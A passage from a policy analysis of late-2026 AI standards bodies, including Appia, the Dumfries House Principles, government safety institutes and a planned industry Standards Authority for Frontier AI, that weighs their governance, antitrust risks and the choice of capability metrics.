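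Mistakes in the criteria could spread widely because Appia wants companies to reuse each other's evidence. If 1,000 companies build products on one model, the model's developer could show once that the model meets the criteria for its part, and the other companies could rely on the result. This would avoid 999 assessments. But if a criterion were too weak, all 1,000 products would have the same gap in their evidence. Companies that supply models to many others therefore have an unusually large stake in how Appia words the criteria for models.

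The specifications will be free to read, unlike most ISO and IEC standards, so another host could continue the work if the Linux Foundation withdrew, though the project would probably need a new name and new staff. Losing Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would do more damage, since Appia needs evidence from companies that develop widely used models.

### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III invited leading figures in AI to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The meeting led to ten principles, which the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that brings together American and European leaders, published on 4 December. The Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that people from companies, government and academia took part in the confidential discussions.

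News reports disagree about who wrote the principles and whether anyone signed them. LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Ditchley drafted the text and that the signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) gives a fuller account of how the text developed and says Ditchley facilitated the discussions. According to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), the companies helped draft the principles and agreed to them, but none has formally signed. The accounts are consistent if Ditchley managed a joint draft that the companies then endorsed without signing.

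The principles call for AI to be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and for humans to decide whether to kill or convict someone or deny them care. They also call for international agreement on red lines, including one on AI that copies itself without permission. They don't require companies to report anything, and no one enforces them. A developer can support all ten without changing a product, because they include no way to test whether a model is honest. Testing this would require a standard or a set of criteria like Appia's.

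Ditchley's director, James Arroyo, told IT-Online that the gathering would not have been possible without the king's "unique convening power". By the conveners' own account, then, the process depended on them. If they left, the published text would remain, but no one else has an evident duty to revise it. Because the discussions were confidential, outsiders can't check whose objections changed the text or whether Ditchley gave every side a fair hearing.

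A parallel American effort has firmer dates. LaCasse reports that a White House task force and leading developers agreed on deadlines for commitments the companies made in September. The companies should have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December, and internal controls and independent committees to review compliance by 31 January 2027. The consequences of missing a deadline are unclear. Still, outside evaluators will need criteria, so these commitments could increase demand for shared ones before any formal committee finishes writing them.

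### The proposal to put government institutes at the centre

Fort's 2024 policy brief proposed giving a central role to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries had recently set up to test advanced AI models. Fort argued that the institutes combine technical expertise with public authority, already work with each other, and don't depend on selling standards. The brief rated three possible arrangements on speed of response, perceived legitimacy and expertise.

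| Model | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Best suited to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Institutes from the 11 signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI safety | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds and tests |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All countries, through SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Terminology and technical compatibility |

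In the first model, the institutes would write standards themselves and could later submit them to SC 42. The second would use standards to build trust between the two leading AI powers, although Fort expects much of the negotiation to happen in private, without companies or civil society. In the third, the institutes would only advise their national standards bodies. Fort considers this the easiest to arrange because the committee already exists.

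The models can operate side by side, with the institutes keeping them consistent. Fort treats this central role as an advantage, but it would also make the institutes a new coordinator with considerable control over the agenda. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses the proposal and likewise accepts that the institutes might work faster than SC 42 but seem less legitimate.

The institutes have since changed direction. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. In December 2025, their international network adopted a name that emphasises measurement and evaluation. China now has a rough counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, but it has not joined the others in writing standards, as it would under the second model.

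The British and American institutes influence standards indirectly. OpenAI says both have tested its systems and that their findings led to improvements. Methods that work in such tests can later become part of a standard. The institutes also provide expertise that companies don't control, which SC 42's national bodies could use to check what industry experts tell them.

Relying on institutes would bring a different risk, because governments can change the institutes' names, budgets and priorities at short notice, much as one agency's contract decision nearly interrupted CVE. If one institute withdrew from the network, the others could continue, but they might lose access to important models. The American institute would be the hardest to replace because many of the leading developers are in the United States.

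### Where the dependence lies

The table compares who does what in each body, and what would happen if its main coordinator left.

| Body | Who convenes | Who drafts | Who pays | Who decides | If the coordinator left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SC 42 | ISO and IEC, with ANSI as secretariat | Experts in working groups | National bodies, employers, buyers of standards | National bodies, one vote each | Another national body could take over |
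| JTC 21 | CEN and CENELEC, with Danish Standards as secretariat | Experts in working groups | National bodies, employers, buyers of standards | National bodies, with weighted votes; the Commission decides on citation | Another national body could take over the secretariat, but nobody could replace the Commission |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its staff | Staff and members' experts | Member companies | A board of member companies | Members could hire new staff |
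| MLCommons | Its staff | Working groups and staff | Mostly members | Working groups and the board | The method would survive, but a successor would need the secret prompts |
| Appia Foundation | Linux Foundation | Members | Member companies | Members and a steering committee; votes by class not published | Another host could continue under a new name |
| Dumfries House Principles | King Charles and Ditchley | Ditchley and participants | Not published | Participants, by agreement | The text would remain, with nobody clearly responsible for revising it |
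| Safety institutes | Governments | Institute staff | Governments | Each government for its own institute | Other institutes could continue with less access to models |

JTC 21's dependence on the Commission is the best-documented case of reliance on one organisation, because it follows from EU law. It is partly deliberate, since the Commission's power to withhold a citation gives companies a reason not to write a standard that falls short of the act. The Dumfries process depended openly on the king and Ditchley, but produced nothing binding.

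Dominance by the coordinator is only a possibility at SC 42, Appia and MLCommons. At MLCommons, secret prompts would make unfair treatment harder for outsiders to detect.

Dominance by groups of companies is a clearer problem at the Frontier Model Forum and Appia, since companies hold every seat at one and supplied every founding member of the other. Industry also has a strong presence at JTC 21, where Gardhouse and colleagues worry that it could weaken the limits on AI agents. But national bodies vote on JTC 21's standards, and the Commission checks them.

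A company can have more influence across standards bodies than its role in any one of them suggests. OpenAI's account of its standards work names nine organisations and projects, including SC 42, the Frontier Model Forum, Appia and the Agentic AI Foundation. If each took half of one employee's time, following all nine would need four or five full-time staff. A large developer can afford this, while a charity with one AI expert might be able to follow two. Limiting votes within each body doesn't reduce this difference.

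The bodies also pass texts to each other. Appia expects that some of its specifications may become formal standards. Its parent organisation within the Linux Foundation has already taken one specification, a format for listing software components, through ISO and IEC. CEN and CENELEC can develop standards in parallel with ISO and IEC. A clause that a few companies write at Appia could therefore pass through SC 42 and JTC 21 and help companies show that they comply with European law. National bodies could reject it, but they would be judging a finished text, and some of the experts advising them might work for the companies that wrote it.

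## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning another body, which would set common rules for testing the most capable AI models before release. The original plan was for a private regulator under government supervision. By late September 2026, the three companies reportedly intended to go ahead without that supervision.

### How the plan arose

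Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, made the original proposal on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He suggested that the United States set up a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Developers would at first volunteer their frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body would use its own benchmarks to define which models count as frontier models, revise its tests perhaps every quarter, and coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger were serious enough. Industry would provide most of the funding.

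The industry had a recent reason to want clear rules. In June the US government used export controls to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, and Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the proposal within about a day, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, although xAI's Elon Musk called it only a good starting point for discussion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft.

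On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the three had been talking for several weeks. Spokespeople for Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not respond to requests for comment, so only OpenAI confirmed the work (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*).

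Most other details come from unnamed people. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to act without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. 李's Chinese summary of the story, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists possible leaders the working group had discussed, including former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Some of them had not yet been approached.

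Two accounts of why the government dropped out differ slightly, though both could be true. 李 attributes it to public opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The White House then reportedly told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already told employees that they could not rely on the government to lead, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

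A second route to shared standards opened on 29 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. In addition to making commitments on controls and audits, the companies promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. These meetings could help establish the authority or make it seem unnecessary. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Donald Trump also suggested a ten-person board to police AI safety, but did not say who would sit on it.

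No reliable report of the authority's launch had appeared by 6 December. Hassabis had stepped down from running Google's AI work in August but remained chair of Google DeepMind. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that he planned to spend more time on policy.

### What the authority would do

According to 李, the authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and spell out how developers should carry out their existing promises. It would also certify auditors' qualifications. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself.

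Rules for auditors would fill a gap. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the accord's signatories have a deadline for hiring an external auditor, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In November OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A standard could list the people and records an assessor must have access to, but OpenAI would then be helping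 to write the rules for its own inspection.

The accord may also affect the authority's first drafts. The signatories' January deadline covers minimum internal standards for their controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. If the authority opens around then, its founders will arrive with finished texts, and smaller developers may have nothing comparable to offer.

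Membership is undecided. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, are not expected to take part in the first round of testing. They could come under the rules later if their models crossed the authority's thresholds, which they might have had no part in setting.

It is also unclear how the authority would enforce its standards. A private body can publish a failed test or withdraw a certificate, and insurers or large customers might act on that. It can stop a release only if the developer has agreed by contract to wait. If each of the three founders also supplied a third of the authority's income, any of them could threaten to withdraw its share after an unwelcome result.

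The authority's work would overlap with that of CAISI, the US government's testing centre. CAISI has agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Some members of the working group reportedly think the centre lacks the resources for the job and want to add further tests. Their concern about resources is reasonable, since Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives the centre's budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre, now renamed CAISSI, had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research. Officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

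*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the White House had not published its framework for vetting models. A private authority that published its methods would let outsiders check more than they can now. But if it had, say, $100 million a year, it would spend ten times as much as the government's centre, and officials would struggle to verify its results.

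Few people are qualified, which makes conflicts of interest hard to avoid. Paul Christiano, whom the working group considered as a scientific adviser, already advises the government's centre and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

### What FINRA has that the authority would lack

Brokerage firms pay for FINRA, but its powers come from federal law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it.

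| | FINRA | The authority, as reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Registered under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934; firms that deal with the public generally have to join | An agreement between companies |
| Regulator above it | The SEC, which can inspect it, change its rules and remove its officers | None |
| New rules | FINRA files them with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and must approve most of them | Not public |
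| Board | More public members than industry members; small, medium and large firms elect their own representatives | Not public; Axios reports that Hassabis wanted an independent majority |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspensions, and bans that can end a career or a business | Not public |
| Appeals | An internal council, then the SEC, then a federal court | Not public |

The SEC's power to refuse a rule is probably the most important safeguard the authority would lack. Suppose the founders chose a threshold that covered a rival's model and narrowly excluded their own. If FINRA proposed a similarly slanted rule, a disadvantaged firm could object during the SEC's public comment period, and the SEC could reject the rule. The authority would have no regulator above it, so the rival could only complain to the authority itself or go to court.

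Compulsory membership also makes FINRA's sanctions effective. A broker that FINRA expels generally cannot keep dealing with the public, whereas an AI developer that left a voluntary authority could still release its model.

Even these safeguards have failed before. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, oversaw the Nasdaq stock market when prices moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers almost never used odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks. The gap between buying and selling prices on those stocks was therefore usually at least 25 cents, when it could have been 12.5 cents. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the dealers had too much influence over the association and that it had failed to police them properly. It made the association reform its board and spend $100 million over five years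 on better enforcement.

Outside academics found the problem, and a public agency had the power to correct it. Researchers could study the AI authority if it published its data, but nobody outside the authority could order it to make such reforms.

The courts may also limit what a private body can do without government review. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The case concerned brokers, but its reasoning is relevant to the later stage of Hassabis's proposal, in which models would have to pass a test to enter the American market. Congress would probably need to give a government agency the power to review the test results.

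### Expertise, exclusion and binding law

The companies argue that testing frontier models takes a lot of computing power and people who know how the models fail. Hassabis wants an industry-funded body partly because it could pay for both. Such a body could also change a test within weeks, far faster than SC 42, the international AI standards committee.

This is a good argument for letting developers help design the tests, but a weaker one for letting them decide what counts as a pass. Engineers might find that a model helps an untrained person complete 30% of the steps in making a dangerous virus. Whether 30% is acceptable depends on how much risk the public should bear, and developers have no special expertise in that. Hassabis himself wants the body to eventually write secret tests without the developers' help.

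On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was "over who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect. Gomez has a commercial interest in the dispute because Cohere competes with all three founders. His concern about participation is still reasonable, since only those three were known to be working on the plan at the time.

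Hassabis's proposal partly addresses this concern, because it would exempt models below the frontier, including those of start-ups, and let any developer that met the benchmarks become a "frontier lab". Cohere's models might never have to be tested. But Hassabis told Axios that being tested would carry prestige. If banks and hospitals came to prefer tested models, an exempt company could lose sales because its models were untested. Letting smaller developers volunteer for the same tests at a modest fee would remove much of this disadvantage.

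Supporters of binding law have a different objection. David Robinson, who helped lead OpenAI's safety work before resigning, told the Los Angeles Times (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, 2026) that the White House accord was "no substitute for hard law" and left companies a lot of freedom. He added that new generations of models now arrive weeks apart. His objection applies even more clearly to an authority with no government role, since a developer under commercial pressure is most likely to leave when a test would delay its product.

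Opponents of a new agency reply that politicians could control it. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, favours independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator that answers to the White House. The informal reporting arrangement at the government's testing centre makes this worry more credible. Congress could address it without leaving the companies to supervise themselves, by putting a private body under a commission whose members serve fixed terms or by letting courts review its decisions.

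The two sides are closer than they may seem. OpenAI says it supports federal legislation, including a framework from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The accord also leaves open the possibility that its commitments will become law. A private authority could develop tests that a law later made compulsory, but it could also give legislators a reason to wait. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' existing safety association, told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies simply to answer public concern.

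### Whether competitors may agree on safety

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a shared standard against its harm to competition, but they are much less tolerant of agreements to fix prices or limit output. A shared test for dangerous biological knowledge looks like an ordinary standard, while a promise by three companies to delay their next models by six months looks more like a limit on output.

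This distinction helps explain why the companies disagree about whether they need an exemption. Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for an exemption to coordinate on safety, and pointed to cooperation between competing airlines. Amodei wants companies to jointly slow the development of the most advanced models, and has said the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for them to discuss doing so. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly.

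Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, said in September that he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption. He thought the companies were asking for barriers against new competitors. According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, such barriers could arise because a company that helps to set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model can clear it. Companies have also lacked official guidance on cooperating with competitors since December 2024, when the antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines. The agencies had not replaced them by July.

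Ferguson is also now a vice chair of the White House task force implementing the accord, so the same official may encourage the companies' meetings and later have to investigate them. The Center for AI Safety suggests that the accord's promise of regular meetings could effectively serve as the waiver Amodei wanted. It would be unreliable, because private parties can bring antitrust cases regardless of the FTC's position.

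Two Supreme Court cases suggest what could cause antitrust problems for the authority. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange told its members to cut their direct telephone lines to two Texas firms, without giving the firms reasons or a hearing. The Court held that the exchange had broken antitrust law, even though it was a legally recognised self-regulator. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against a proposal to allow plastic pipes. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The Court upheld a verdict against the largest of the steel pipe makers, although they had followed the association's rules.

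Under a 2004 act of Congress, a standards body that notifies the government of its work can limit the damages it pays in an antitrust case to the actual loss, instead of the usual three times that amount. To qualify, the body must have procedures that provide for openness, balance, due process, appeals and consensus. This would give the authority a practical reason to adopt these safeguards. The act does not protect the companies that take part, so the founders would still need to be careful about what they agreed.

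Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a further exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to copy their models. By September the exemption had reportedly become part of the annual defence bill. It would cover sharing information but not agreeing on a slowdown, so the most contentious part of Hassabis's proposal would remain at legal risk.

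*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and discusses how to organise safety talks until the US government takes the lead. Trade associations already use precautions that would suit such talks. A lawyer attends, the group keeps to a written agenda, and nobody discusses prices, customers or release dates. The AI companies could also publish their minutes and invite government observers and smaller competitors. These precautions would make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate, but they would create the records needed to check whether the founders had dominated the process.

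### Choosing the yardstick

An argument in late 2026 over how to measure AI shows how much power the authority could gain from a technical choice. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and companies would need adequate safeguards to pass each one. As the measure, they suggested perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. The suggestion came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

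Suppose a model predicts each word of a four-word passage before seeing it, and gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Multiplying these gives 1/256. The perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity.

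Perplexity is useful because it is a single number that anyone with the right access can calculate from the same text, and because it measures general ability without a new exam for every skill. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's figures and an offer to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results and can make it much better at a task without making it better at predicting text.

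The choice of metric could favour one company over another. Suppose model A has a perplexity of 5 and can complete tasks that take a person 40 hours, while model B has a perplexity of 6 and can complete 80-hour tasks. A minimum perplexity of 5.5 would stop A, and a maximum task length of 60 hours would stop B. If A's developer wrote the only proposal, it would have a reason to choose task length and could defend that choice on technical grounds.

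California's law on frontier AI also has a gap. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer.

OpenAI influenced the agenda by proposing a measure first, and Anthropic's reply dealt largely with that measure. But OpenAI did not control the agenda, because Kaplan had the data to answer and could do so in public within days. Nothing in the exchange shows that either company chose its position to help its own models. In a closed working group, a smaller developer might see the measure only after the founders had agreed on it. If the developer could then only accept or reject the measure, and rejecting it meant having no limit, the founders would have the agenda setter's advantage.

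### A test for the founding documents

The authority has no public charter, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether a few companies would dominate it. The following test applies findings from older standards bodies to the documents the founders would have to write. None of the parties has proposed this test, and its numbers are illustrative.

A board of 15 could cap frontier developers at five seats, which matches ANSI's one-third limit for safety standards. If important decisions needed ten votes, five developers could not block a proposal that all the other directors supported, but six could. The charter should treat companies with large stakes in each other as linked. Google's parent company is an investor in Anthropic, for example, so a seat for each may give one set of interests more weight than it appears to have. The rules for choosing the ten independent directors matter just as much,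 because founders who pick all ten can fill those seats with people who share their views. Universities, consumer groups and other outside bodies should therefore make the nominations, and candidates should disclose any shares, grants or pay from developers.

The documents should let any three directors put an alternative draft to a vote. Each proposed threshold should come with a list of the existing models it would cover and the results under at least one other measure. This would have revealed the difference between models A and B before anyone voted. The authority would probably have to borrow engineers from its members, so it should publish their employers' names and bar the engineers from writing tests for their own employers' models. Some details of dangerous tests must stay secret, but an outside reviewer with security clearance could check them.

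The authority needs enough secure funding to keep operating if a dispute leads a funder to leave. With an annual budget of $100 million and three equal founders, one departure would remove $33.3 million a year. A reserve of $100 million would cover that gap for three years, or fund the whole authority for one year if all three left. A cap of 20% per funder would require at least five unrelated funders, so the charter should set dates for lowering the cap to that level. Members should also commit their fees several years in advance and owe them even if they leave. A developer could still leave after failing a test, but it would save no money until its commitment ended.

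Developers need a way to appeal a failed test, and outsiders need a way to appeal a standard that is too weak or that a few companies have dominated. The charter should give outsiders this right without requiring them to join. Arbitrators from outside the authority should hear both kinds of appeal and have the power to send a decision back. Appeals about releases must be quick because the review period would last only 30 days. A ten-day deadline might be workable if the arbitrators were on standby, and the developer should agree to hold back the model until they decide. Challenges to a standard can take longer, but the forensic examiners' case took two and a half years to reach a hearing, and an appeal that slow would be useless when new models arrive within weeks.

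The founders should make the authority replaceable before anyone depends on it. A separate trust could own its name and keep copies of its tests, including the secret ones. The non-developer directors could have the power to move the testing work to another organisation, with a full review every three years. The founding documents should also require the authority to hand over its tests, results and records within a fixed period if Congress creates a regulator. Otherwise, the regulator would have to rebuild the tests or bargain for them with the companies it was meant to supervise.
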